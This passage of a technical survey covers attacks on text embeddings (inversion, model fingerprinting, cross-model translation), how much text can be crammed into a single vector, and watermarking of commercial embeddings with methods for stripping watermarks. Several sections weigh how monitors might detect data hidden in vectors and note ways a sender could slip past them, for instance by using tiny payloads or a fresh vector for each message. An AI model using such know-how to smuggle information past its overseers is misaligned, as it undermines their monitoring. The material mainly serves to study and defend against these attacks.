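Some secret transformations offer little protection once pairs of texts and their vectors leak. Chen and colleagues rearranged the entries of OpenAI vectors in one test and multiplied the vectors by a secret matrix in another. The ROUGE-L score of the recovered text fell only from 38 to 34 in the first test and 32 in the second, because a matrix fitted to the leaked pairs can largely undo both changes. The user-specific transformations that Zhuang and colleagues propose would have the same weakness if they were linear.

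Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that differential privacy is effective against ALGEN, although they conclude that none of the defences they tested is effective. On a collection of short sentences, it cut ROUGE-L to between 11 and 13, and random vectors scored 12. At the weakest privacy setting, the protected vectors remained almost as useful for classification as unprotected ones. A stronger attack might still get past this defence.

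### Querying the model for each text

An attacker who can query the embedding model can use a language model to guess the text behind a stolen embedding. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, ZSinvert starts with a rough draft from an open-ended prompt, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, keeping the versions whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. Vec2text also compares embeddings this way, but it uses a specially trained corrector. ZSinvert uses a general language model instead, so it works on any embedding model the attacker can query.

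Zero2Text builds the text one token at a time and tries to save queries:

1. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 possible next tokens.
2. The attacker embeds each resulting fragment with a model on their own computer and uses a matrix to estimate what the victim's model would have produced.
3. The attacker sends only the most promising fragments to the victim's model.
4. The returned vectors provide new pairs, which the attacker uses to refit the matrix and score all the fragments again.
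5. The ten best fragments go into the next round, up to a limit of 32 tokens.

The matrix does the same job as in ALGEN, but the attacker fits it separately for each stolen vector, using fragments that increasingly resemble the hidden text. The score of a fragment is

S = Z(fluency) + c · Z(similarity),

where Z puts the two quantities on a common scale and *c* measures how well the matrix has predicted real vectors so far. Early on the matrix is unreliable, so fluency counts for more.

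Kim and colleagues tested 200 search passages and 200 medical texts. On OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text reached a ROUGE-L of 26 on the search passages, compared with 15 for ALGEN and 9 for vec2text. The comparison favours Zero2Text, because the other methods were given only 1,000 pairs of texts and embeddings, drawn from a different kind of text, and vec2text was not designed to work with so few.

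In one example, Zero2Text reconstructed a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation and for heating and ventilation. It recovered the name and the use in building automation, but left out heating and ventilation and added that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in the industry. Someone reading only the output could not tell which details came from the original passage.

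The attack also has to start again for every text, using 2,180 queries each time. Recovering about 4,000 texts takes as many queries as Elaasar and Lopes needed to embed their 8.8 million training passages. Zero2Text therefore suits a thief who wants a few particular documents, while training a dedicated attack makes more sense for a whole database.

### Finding out which model to query

Querying an embedding model helps only if the attacker knows which model produced the stolen vectors. The number of entries in each vector narrows the possibilities. Of the 13 open models that Raelijohn and colleagues tested, only one produces vectors with 2,560 entries, but six produce vectors with 768.

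Raelijohn and colleagues show how to identify the model behind a search system without seeing any vectors. The attacker needs a copy of the system's documents and a list of candidate models. They embed the documents with each candidate, send a question to the real system and compare the results using the Jaccard index:

J = (documents in both results) / (documents in either result)

Suppose the real system returns documents 1, 2 and 3, and a candidate returns 1, 2 and 4. The two results share two of four distinct documents, so J is 0.5. The right model should always give J = 1, so the attacker can rule that candidate out.

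When the system returned three documents per query, 1,249 of 7,433 generated questions could each identify the right embedding model. With five documents, 4,547 could, because longer results give the models more chances to differ. Strings of random letters worked even better, and all 11 succeeded. In a test with a real RAG application and three candidate embedding models, the language model refused to answer such strings, but the application still displayed the retrieved passages.

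Operators can refuse to return documents whose similarity to the query is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the random strings worked any more, while 580 of the ordinary questions still did. How much the threshold harms search depends on the model. With LaBSE, a multilingual model, the share of relevant documents found fell from 54% to 15%. With e5-large-v2, even a threshold of 0.75 did not make search worse, but it also removed almost nothing.

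The attacker needs the same documents as the target system, so the attack suits search systems built on public collections. An attacker would want to steal the users' questions from such a system, since these may mention an illness or a family problem. To attack a system built on a company's private files, the attacker would need another way to identify the model.

### Translating vectors from an unknown model

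Vec2vec removes the need to identify the model. It relies on different embedding models tending to place the same texts close together, even though their numbers look unrelated. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) gives the example of "I love your dog" and "I love my cat", whose similarity should be about the same in any good model. In the same way, you could line up two maps of the same country that have no place names, even if one were rotated, by comparing the distances between towns, as long as each map showed enough of them.

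The attacker has vectors from an unknown model M₁ and can embed public texts with a known model M₂. No text needs to appear in both sets. The translator is a neural network with three parts. An input adapter A₁ reads vectors from M₁, a shared network T converts them to a common representation, and an output adapter B₂ writes vectors in the format of M₂:

F₁(**u**) = B₂(T(A₁(**u**)))

A second translator, F₂, goes the other way and uses the same shared network. Training combines four goals:

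- **Plausible output.** Another network learns to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that it cannot tell apart.
- **Reconstruction.** A vector that enters the common representation and returns to its own format should come back unchanged.
- **Round trips.** Translating a vector to the other format and back should return the original, so training reduces ‖F₂(F₁(**u**)) − **u**‖².
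- **Preserved similarities.** Two vectors should be as similar after translation as they were before.

Plausible output alone would not be enough, since a translator could turn a recipe's vector into an ordinary vector for a football report. When Jha and colleagues removed either the round-trip requirement or the requirement to preserve similarities, the share of vectors translated correctly in one test fell from 91% to zero.

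For the main tests, they trained each translator on two sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then translated new vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same text. Between models from different families, the nearest vector was the right one for 82% to 100% of texts, while matching without translation was no better than chance. Three of the five models are derived from BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation.

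These matching rates are better evidence than the cosine similarities, which reached 0.92 in the results tables (0.96 in the introduction). A rival method had a cosine similarity of 0.85 on one pair of models but matched almost no texts correctly. It produces weighted averages of many vectors, and an average can be fairly close to every vector in a collection without being much closer to the correct one.

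### Diagnoses and emails

Translation worked less well on text unlike the training data. On hospital records, between 1% and 60% of vectors from different model families matched the right record.

To infer diagnoses, Jha and colleagues compared each translated record with 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one of the ten nearest applied to the patient. Across model families, the success rate was 9% to 36% with translation, 3% to 20% without it, and 76% to 100% with genuine vectors from the known model. Translation brought no improvement in two of the 14 pairings. Among the three related models, it lowered the success rate every time.

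Jha and colleagues also ran ZSinvert on the translated vectors of 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction revealed any information about the original, and it answered yes for up to 80% of them with the best pairs of models. Revealing any information is a low bar. For example, a request to approve an expense report came out as a mention of an upcoming expense statement, which reveals the email's topic but not who spent what. Other reconstructions did contain names, dates and financial information.

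None of this recovers the exact text, so a thief couldn't rely on vec2vec to get a password or an account number, but might be able to use it to find which of 100,000 stolen emails concern a lawsuit. In one respect vec2vec is a greater threat than vec2text, because keeping the embedding model secret doesn't protect against it.

### What vec2vec needs

Small databases are safer than large ones. Jha and colleagues kept a million vectors from the known model and reduced the number from the unknown model, because a thief is more likely to have too few of those. The translator matched 92% of texts correctly with a million stolen vectors, 81% with 50,000, and only 1% with 10,000.

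Training is also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and a full run usually took between one and seven days on a GPU. A real attacker couldn't measure accuracy, because that requires knowing which vectors belong together, and would need some other way to recognise the good runs.

Mini-vec2vec removes much of this difficulty. Dar replaces the neural network with a matrix that does little more than rotate the vectors. The method groups each set of vectors into clusters, then matches clusters across the two sets by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own set. It uses the matched clusters to find a first rotation, then improves it step by step. Dar reports that the method needs about 60,000 vectors and an ordinary processor, and that it translates as well as vec2vec or better.

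Both methods still require the attacker to have text similar to the text that was embedded. Dar assumes that the two sets of texts come from the same kind of source, and Jha and colleagues drew both sets from Natural Questions for training. An attacker with vectors from a law firm would have to find public text that resembles the firm's files. If the two collections cover different subjects, their clusters may not correspond, which would leave little to align.

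### Inversion as a check on stored vectors

A monitor could use the same tools to check whether a stored vector matches the text filed with it. Suppose an insider stores the embedding of a confidential merger plan with the text of a canteen menu, intending to copy the vector out later. Inverting the vector should produce text about a merger, and even a rough reconstruction is enough for the monitor to notice that the subject is wrong.

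The monitor also has an advantage over a thief, since the database usually holds the text next to each vector. A monitor who doesn't have the original model can fit ALGEN's matrix on thousands of these pairs. The monitor can then check a chunk without generating any text, by embedding the stored text with any public model, using the matrix to convert the stored vector to that model's space, and flagging the chunk if the two vectors are far apart. If the original model is available, recomputing the embedding is simpler and much more precise. Inversion is most useful when the text is missing, for instance if the organisation has deleted its documents and kept the vectors.

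All these methods except recomputation would probably miss a small numerical payload. Changing each of 1,536 entries by 0.0004 moves a vector by about 0.016. In Chen and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the converted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the correct ones, which for vectors of length 1 is a distance of about 0.37. That error is more than twenty times as large as the change made by the payload. Inverting the altered vector to text would not help much either, because such a small change barely affects the information the vector holds about the text.

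Larger payloads might be detectable because they make inversion fail. A payload that changed the entries by about 0.01 could disrupt vec2text as much as the random noise that Morris and colleagues tested as a defence. A monitor could then treat a vector whose text it cannot recover as suspicious. This approach appears to be untested.

False alarms would be the main difficulty. Vec2text fails on most longer passages and does worse on rounded vectors, so most of the vectors it could not invert would contain no hidden data. Someone hiding data could also keep the changes to the vectors too small to affect Vec2text much.

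If inversion recovers a short text exactly, a monitor can embed the text again and subtract the result from the stored vector. Only small computational differences should remain, so anything larger would be evidence of tampering and might contain the payload. Vec2text may be accurate enough for this on clean vectors, but a payload would alter the same numbers that guide its corrections. A test could run Vec2text on clean and altered vectors of the same texts and count how often each kind leaves a difference too large to be computational.

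## How much text a single vector can hold

Inversion attacks set only a minimum for how much text a vector can hold. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, found single vectors from which a language model could reproduce about 1,200 words. Other researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a language model's internal vectors identify the exact prompt. Neither result is about the embeddings in a vector database. Three kinds of vector are easy to confuse here:

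- A retrieval embedding is the kind discussed so far, with one vector per text.
- A hidden state is the vector that a language model computes internally at one layer for one token. A 20-token prompt has 20 hidden states at each layer.
- A crammed vector is one that someone has adjusted, number by number, until a language model that receives it as input writes a chosen text.

### The counting bound

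A vector of *d* numbers with *b* bits each can take at most 2^(*d*·*b*) different values. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^*L* texts of *L* tokens. If every text is to have its own vector, there must be at least as many vectors as texts:

|V|^*L* ≤ 2^(*d*·*b*), and therefore *L* ≤ *d*·*b* / log₂|V|

Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, takes input vectors of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each vector holds 32,768 bits. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so specifying one takes about 16.97 bits, and a vector can hold at most 1,931 arbitrary tokens. Llama-3.1-8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits, which raises the limit to 3,862 tokens.

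The bound assumes that every sequence of tokens is equally likely, including gibberish. Ordinary English is much more predictable, so it needs fewer bits per token. If a good code needed only 4 bits per token, 65,536 bits could hold about 16,000 tokens of a novel. But the bound doesn't show that any practical method can recover the text.

### Cramming a text into one input vector

A language model normally looks up a vector for each input token in a fixed table. Kuratov and colleagues put a vector of their own, initially random numbers, in front of a text and measured how well the model predicted each token of that text. They then adjusted the vector up to 5,000 times to improve the predictions, without changing the model. Each text needed its own vector, which took 10 to 20 minutes to find on one GPU for larger models and longer texts.

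They tried 50 passages at each length from old books in the Project Gutenberg library, and counted a length as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. They also tried sequences of random dictionary words. The table gives the longest successful texts and the average information gain, a measure of how much the vector contributed.

| Language model | Bits in the vector | Books: tokens | Books: gain in bits | Random words: tokens | Random words: gain in bits |
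|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32,768 | 160 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65,536 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

The limit for Llama-3.1-8B on the books lies between 1,568 tokens and 2,048, the next length tested. Results were almost the same on fan fiction published after the models' release, so the models were not simply remembering the books.

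### Information gain

A language model can guess many of the tokens in a book without any help. Information gain leaves out what the model could already predict. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, that token costs 3 bits, because −log₂(1/8) = 3. If the vector raises the probability to 1/2, the cost falls to 1 bit and the gain is 2 bits. For a whole text with tokens t₁, …, tₙ,

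H = −Σᵢ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

information gain = H without the vector − H with the vector

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain of 4,866 bits is about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector. Kuratov and colleagues measure utilisation differently, dividing the average number of extra tokens the model gets right because of the vector (1,094) by the counting bound (3,862), which gives 28%. The second figure is higher because the bound counts 17 bits for every token, whereas the vector had to supply only about 3 bits per token of a book. The 7% figure is more informative for hidden data, since an encryption key, for example, has no predictable parts.

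The results for random words support this, since Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce only half as many tokens but the information gain was nearly the same. A vector for this model therefore holds roughly 4,500 to 4,900 bits, or about 600 bytes. It can hold more tokens of predictable text because each token needs fewer bits.

Six hundred bytes is not much for a vector that takes up 8,192. Kuratov and colleagues point out that the vector takes up more storage than the plain text it reproduces, while zlib, an ordinary compression program, shrinks the same books to less than half their size. Someone who only wants to hide a file in a vector can fit more by writing compressed data into its digits. Cramming is more relevant when the receiver is a language model that accepts vectors as input, as in systems whose agents exchange vectors instead of text.

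The capacity also depends on the model that reads the vector. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. From a single vector of 4,096 numbers, the model could reproduce 97 tokens with one layer, 400 with four, and 1,438 with all 32. More text can be stored across several vectors. Kuratov and colleagues got Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

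### When 99% accuracy is not enough

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with teacher forcing, which means they gave the model the correct preceding text before each prediction. A receiver who has only the vector doesn't have that text, so the model has to continue from its own output.

When Tarasov and colleagues stopped the search at about 99% accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced only 0.4% of the text on its own. It got the first two tokens wrong in all 50 texts and then wrote something else. Continuing the search to an average accuracy of 99.96% raised the reproduced share to 40%, but the share varied greatly between texts.

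Their own method, progressive cramming, requires perfect accuracy from the start:

1. Adjust the vector until the model reproduces the first token of the text.
2. Add the next token and continue adjusting the same vector until the model reproduces both.
3. Keep adding tokens until the search can no longer reach perfect reproduction in the steps allowed.

With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens (standard deviation 380), and the information gain was 4,391 bits. The original estimate was therefore only slightly too high, although a run on just ten texts averaged 1,064 tokens.

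Even these vectors sometimes fail. The paper's main results show 100% accuracy in free generation, but one of its appendices reports 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Tarasov and colleagues trace the failures to tiny computational differences. The search stops as soon as the correct token scores slightly higher than the runner-up. During generation, the software adds the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits and put the runner-up ahead. One such mistake near the beginning makes all the text after it wrong.

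A sender can prevent this by continuing the search until the correct token scores well above the others. With a large enough margin, reproduction was perfect again, but the capacity fell to 700 tokens, or 843 when the search was restricted to fewer dimensions. The receiver could instead repeat the computation exactly as the sender ran it, which would not reduce capacity. In a test, this restored most of the lost tokens. For a hidden message, 700 to 850 tokens is the safer estimate unless both sides control the software.

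All these figures depend on how good the search is. When Tarasov and colleagues required no margin, the restricted search raised the average from 1,438 to 1,697 tokens, so better methods may fit more tokens into a single vector.

### Could a monitor recognise a crammed vector?

High attention to a vector may be a sign that it is crammed with text. At each layer, a language model updates a token's hidden state with information from earlier positions, and the attention weights determine what share comes from each. Tarasov and colleagues found that crammed vectors received 20 to 60% of the attention in some intermediate layers.

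Language models often pay a lot of attention to whatever comes first, even in normal text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary marker that opens a text draws 71% of the attention, averaged over all layers, while a crammed vector in the same position draws 38%. In Pythia-1.4B, the crammed vector draws more than the marker, 37% compared with 24%. A simple alarm for high attention would therefore go off on normal text, and a monitor would need a separate baseline for each model.

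Cramming doesn't depend on high attention to the vector. Tarasov and colleagues blocked the model's access to the vector one layer at a time. Blocking access at an early layer made the reproduced text much less accurate, but blocking it at a late layer, where attention was highest, made hardly any difference. Someone hiding a message might therefore be able to find vectors that work with less attention, though nobody appears to have tried.

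Damage to other tasks is a more promising sign. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage, a crammed vector cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 62% to 41%, even though the passage was still in the prompt. Guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, accuracy was 63% without a vector, 62.7% with a random vector, and 48% with a vector that encoded the worked examples. When the vector encoded the question as well, the model gave no readable answers and accuracy fell to zero.

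A monitor could put a suspicious vector in front of some ordinary questions and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy after a random vector. It would need perhaps two hundred questions per vector to tell a drop of 15 percentage points from chance. These experiments don't establish that such a check would work, because each vector encoded material from the test it accompanied, not an unrelated secret, and Tarasov and colleagues did not measure false alarms on harmless vectors trained for other purposes.

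A simpler check is to compare each input vector with the rows of the model's lookup table. When a language model receives ordinary text, every input vector matches a row, so a vector that matches none did not come from text. Some systems also feed the model images or specially trained vectors, which may not match either, so there the check would only narrow the search. The monitor could then give the unmatched vectors to the model and see what it writes. If the model writes out the message, the monitor has both detected and read it. This requires the model that the receiver uses, and probably the same numerical settings.

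A list of known bad vectors would not help a monitor, because a sender can use a new vector each time for the same message. Kuratov and colleagues compressed each of several 64-token texts into a vector multiple times, from different random starting points. Vectors for the same text almost never had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and many were no more alike than vectors for different texts.

### Why different prompts give different hidden states

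Crammed vectors come from a deliberate search, whereas a language model produces hidden states whenever it reads a prompt. These hidden states may identify the prompt exactly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that the mapping from prompts to last-token hidden states is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different hidden states.

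The proof covers decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and underlie most chatbots. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth components (technically, real-analytic ones). The model's initial parameters must come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

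Take two prompts *s* and *s′*, and write **r**(*s*; θ) for the last hidden state of a model with parameters θ. The squared distance between the two hidden states is

*h*(θ) = ‖**r**(*s*; θ) − **r**(*s′*; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function like *h* is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters for which the two hidden states differ, so *h* is not zero everywhere, and random parameters have zero probability of landing where it is zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair shares a hidden state is also zero. The last part of the proof shows that training cannot move a region of parameters with volume onto a set with none.

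Someone can deliberately create exceptions by giving two tokens the same input vector, so that swapping them changes nothing in the model. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, adds that the guarantee may fail if training clips the gradients or uses low-precision numbers, both of which are common.

### Exact numbers and real computers

The theorem treats hidden states as lists of exact real numbers, and even one exact real number can hold unlimited information. But a computer stores only a limited number of digits. By the counting bound, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has fewer possible values than there are prompts of 3,863 tokens from Llama's vocabulary, so some of those prompts must share a hidden state. This doesn't contradict the theorem. The prompts that share a state may also all be gibberish that no one would type.

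Tests on realistic prompts have found hardly any collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts in six language models. They found no collisions among the roughly 5 billion pairs. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar hidden states and added every possible next token to each. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

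The precision of the hidden states matters. Von Strauss found no collisions after rounding them to 8 bits per number, but found a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the models' parameters, which still leaves the hidden states with finely graded values. Von Strauss also found that, in the hardest cases, changing a token moves the hidden state less when the prompt is longer. Those prompts still have distinct hidden states, but a smaller error is enough to confuse them.

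### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own hidden state, one could in principle recover a prompt from its hidden state by trying every possible prompt. For ten tokens from Llama's vocabulary, that would take about 10⁵¹ attempts. SIPIT, the recovery algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, avoids this search by using the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs the model on a, b and c in turn and finds that a matches. The second hidden state depends on the first two tokens, so the attacker tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and finds that "a b" matches. A prompt of *T* tokens takes at most *T* · |V| attempts, or about 1.3 million for ten tokens in Llama. SIPIT also uses gradients to try the most likely tokens first, and on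 average it tested less than 0.22% of the vocabulary in the larger models.

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and recovering it took 28 seconds on average. They also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from each of two larger models with 4-bit parameters, taking an average of nine minutes per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. Small errors in the hidden states don't prevent recovery as long as each is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

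Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant on GPT-2 Small. For each position, they adjusted a continuous input vector until the model produced nearly the right hidden state, then tested the nearest real tokens in order. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% with 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but doubling the adjustments alone raised the rate to about 84%. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

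The slower method failed most often on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose input vectors lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, so an imperfect reconstruction may still contain the most sensitive parts. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords might be easier to recover than ordinary prose, but they did not test any.

The paper also gives a way to check a result without knowing the original prompt. After choosing a token, the method runs the model on it and compares the hidden state with the target. The total error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct reconstructions, but was about ten billion times larger for wrong ones by the end of the prompt. A monitor auditing stored hidden states could use this check to confirm that it had recovered the right prompt.

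All these methods need the model and a hidden state for every token. The theorem still guarantees that only one text could have produced a given last hidden state, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding that text efficiently to future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to reconstruct text from a single last-token hidden state. It recovered about half of the words in 16-token passages and a smaller share in longer ones, though it usually got the topic right.

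### What this means for retrieval embeddings

The 1,568-token result doesn't show that an ordinary embedding contains three pages of recoverable text. Kuratov and colleagues could choose any vector that made the model write the right words, whereas an embedding model has to place similar texts close together. They note that systems that compute such vectors directly from a text, without a search, usually can't losslessly compress more than about ten tokens into each vector. Vec2text does better, but only on short passages.

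A crammed vector would also make a poor retrieval embedding. Crammed vectors for the same text can point in very different directions, so a search would rarely find the right document. Someone could still store one in a vector database as the embedding of an innocent text, but anyone who recomputed that text's embedding would see that the two didn't match.

The injectivity theorem doesn't cover every embedding model either. GTR-base, the main target of vec2text, uses an encoder, which reads the whole text at once instead of from left to right. The theorem is relevant to some newer embedding models, which use the last hidden state of a decoder-only language model. But SIPIT still would not work on a stolen database of their embeddings, because it needs one vector per token and the database has only one per text. Słowikowski and Majewski write that their method applies directly to services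 that return embeddings from GPT-type models, but it also needs one vector per token. Rep2Text is a closer comparison for a single stored vector, and it recovers much less.

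## Watermarks hidden in commercial embeddings

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Cohere sell embeddings, and a customer can use them to train a competing model. The customer sends a large collection of texts to the service, saves the vectors, and trains a model to produce the same vectors from the same texts. This costs far less than developing an embedding model from scratch. Shetty (2025) notes in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* that a copy that draws on several services can even outperform the original.

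The seller has trouble telling a copier from an ordinary customer, and cannot inspect the copied model. But if the copier starts selling embeddings, the original seller can buy some and look for a watermark. This works only if a model trained on watermarked embeddings learns to reproduce the watermark. In simulated tests, researchers buy embeddings from OpenAI, add the watermarks themselves, and train a copy based on BERT, a small language model.

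### Trigger words and a secret vector

The first such scheme was EmbMarker, which Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, introduced. The seller picks 20 moderately common trigger words and one secret vector, the target **t**. If the words were too common, the mark would damage too many vectors. If they were too rare, the copy would not learn it. When a text contains trigger words, the service mixes its embedding **e** with the target:

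q = min(number of different trigger words in the text, 4) / 4

marked vector = [(1 − q)·**e** + q·**t**] / ‖(1 − q)·**e** + q·**t**‖

If the original vector is **e** = (1, 0) and the target is **t** = (0, 1), one trigger word makes q 0.25 and the mixture (0.75, 0.25). Scaled to length 1, the mixture becomes (0.95, 0.32). Its similarity to the target is now 0.32 instead of 0, and its similarity to the original is still 0.95. A text with four trigger words gets the target itself, but few texts have that many, so customers hardly notice. In a test on film reviews, a classifier was 93.6% accurate with marked vectors and 93.8% accurate with unmarked ones.

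To test a suspected copy, the seller sends it some texts made of four trigger words and others made of four ordinary words. If the copy learned the mark, its vectors for the trigger texts will be closer to the target than its vectors for the ordinary texts. For a copy trained on film reviews, the average difference in cosine similarity was 0.041, compared with about −0.001 for a copy of the unmarked service.

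The seller then runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two sets of similarities. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. The p-values were below 0.00001 on all four datasets. Peng and colleagues suggest claiming infringement only when the p-value is below 0.005, but most later studies use 0.05. The looser threshold risks a false accusation, because on two datasets Peng and colleagues report the p-value for an unmarked service only as "above 0.03".

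The ownership test combines many vectors into a single yes-or-no answer. If the similarities of individual texts vary by about 0.1, a gap of 0.04 between the group averages would be clear with 100 texts in each group, but almost impossible to detect from a single text. EmbMarker also adds the same target every time, so more marked vectors make the seller more certain of the answer but don't add to the message. A working watermark therefore doesn't show that someone could send a long message through embeddings. To do that, the sender would have to vary the mark, and the receiver would have to read each variation from one or a few vectors.

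### Finding the shared direction

EmbMarker's main weakness was its constant target. Because all marked vectors move towards the same point, the vectors of two texts with trigger words become more similar than the texts' meanings justify. Shetty, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *WARDEN*, looked for such pairs by comparing the service's vectors with those of an unrelated embedding model. They then identified the directions that the suspicious vectors shared. A combination of these directions matched the secret target with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

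Removing those directions before training the copy cut the ownership signal on film reviews from 0.036 to 0.010 and lowered classification accuracy from 93.1% to 90.5%. A monitor looking for hidden data could use the same approach, because a component too faint to notice in one vector can become obvious when thousands of vectors share it. The monitor would need the texts as well as the vectors to know how similar each pair should be.

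WARDEN, the same researchers' defence, uses several secret targets and divides the trigger words among them. The seller tests for each target separately and claims infringement if any test is positive. Using several targets makes the watermark harder to remove but raises the risk of accusing an innocent company. If five independent tests each have a 5% false positive rate, an innocent company has a 23% chance of being accused. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* that WARDEN's own experiments produced false positives in some settings with three or more targets.

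### Different positions in each vector

ESpeW, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS*, also uses trigger words and a secret target, but it changes only some of a vector's entries. It replaces the entries closest to zero with the target's entries at the same positions. If the vector is (0.70, 0.02, −0.71, −0.05), ESpeW might replace the second and fourth numbers. These positions vary from text to text, so no fixed set of entries reveals the watermark. The marked vectors must still lean towards the target on average for the ownership test to work.

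Wang and colleagues removed the 50 strongest shared directions from vectors for film reviews. This defeated EmbMarker and WARDEN, but ESpeW's p-value stayed below 10⁻¹¹, even after removing 1,000 directions had cut classification accuracy to 74%.

Later tests gave conflicting results. Chen and colleagues also found that ESpeW survived on all four datasets, but *From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that it clearly failed on two of them, with p-values above 0.34. *RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists ESpeW as resistant, but its film-review figures match Wang and colleagues' exactly, so they probably don't come from an independent test.

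The studies also disagree about how much ESpeW changes a vector. Wang and colleagues report a drop in cosine similarity of less than 1%, whereas Chen and colleagues measured about 3% and Li and colleagues about 8%. The averages may cover different texts. Vectors for texts without trigger words don't change, so including them would lower the average.

ESpeW may also leave individual vectors with too few entries near zero, because it overwrites the entries closest to zero and most of the replacements are larger in magnitude. If the entries of a 1,536-number vector follow a bell curve, 384 of them lie within about a third of a standard deviation of zero. When ESpeW overwrites a quarter of the vector, as in some of Wang and colleagues' tests, it replaces all 384, and only about a quarter of the replacements fall within that range, leaving roughly 100. A monitor could look for this shortage by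 counting the entries near zero. Real embeddings do not follow a bell curve exactly, and this check appears to be untested.

### Varying the text

If "day" is a trigger word, a watermarked embedding service adds its mark to both "happy day" and "sad day". In *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile*, Fei, Yi and colleagues (2024) used this to identify texts that trigger the mark. They added ten unrelated passages to each text, one at a time, and requested an embedding for each version. The added passages change the text's meaning, which spreads the vectors out, but they stay closer together if the text contains trigger words because the mark makes part of each vector the same.

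They tried this on 5,000 texts from each of four datasets. On emails, film reviews and one of the two news datasets, the test caught between 84% and 100% of the marked texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.3% of the clean ones. On the other news dataset, AG News, it caught at least 97% of marked texts but also flagged about 20% of clean ones, so most of the texts it flagged were clean. AG News articles are much longer, which may be why adding a passage changes their embeddings less.

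A copier can drop the flagged texts and train on the rest. For EmbMarker, this raised the p-value to around 0.1, so the seller could no longer prove ownership. For WARDEN, the p-value rose only to around 0.01, which is too high to prove ownership under Peng and colleagues' threshold but low enough under a threshold of 0.05. Fei and colleagues did not test ESpeW.

A monitor who can submit texts to the service has a large advantage, because they can write texts that share a trigger word but differ in meaning, and change one thing at a time. A monitor who has only stored vectors needs the collection to already contain such texts. Querying this way takes ten extra queries per text and works only if the service itself adds the mark. If an insider alters vectors after the embedding model has produced them, new queries will return clean vectors, and varying the text won't reveal the change.

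### Rewording and secret matrices

Someone copying an embedding model can also weaken the watermark without finding it. In *WET*, Shetty, Xu and Lau (2024) reworded each text several times and trained the copy on the average of the resulting vectors. Some rewordings drop the trigger words, so averaging dilutes the watermark. On emails, rewording by GPT-3.5 cut the AUC of WARDEN's ownership test from 0.97 to 0.69, while classification accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 92.8%.

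Their alternative, WET, does without trigger words. The service multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix **T** and scales the result to length 1. To check a copy, the seller multiplies its vectors by the pseudo-inverse **T**⁺ and compares the results with the original embeddings. Averaging several versions of a text doesn't remove the mark, because the average of the transformed vectors is itself a transformed vector:

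(**Ta** + **Tb**) / 2 = **T**(**a** + **b**) / 2

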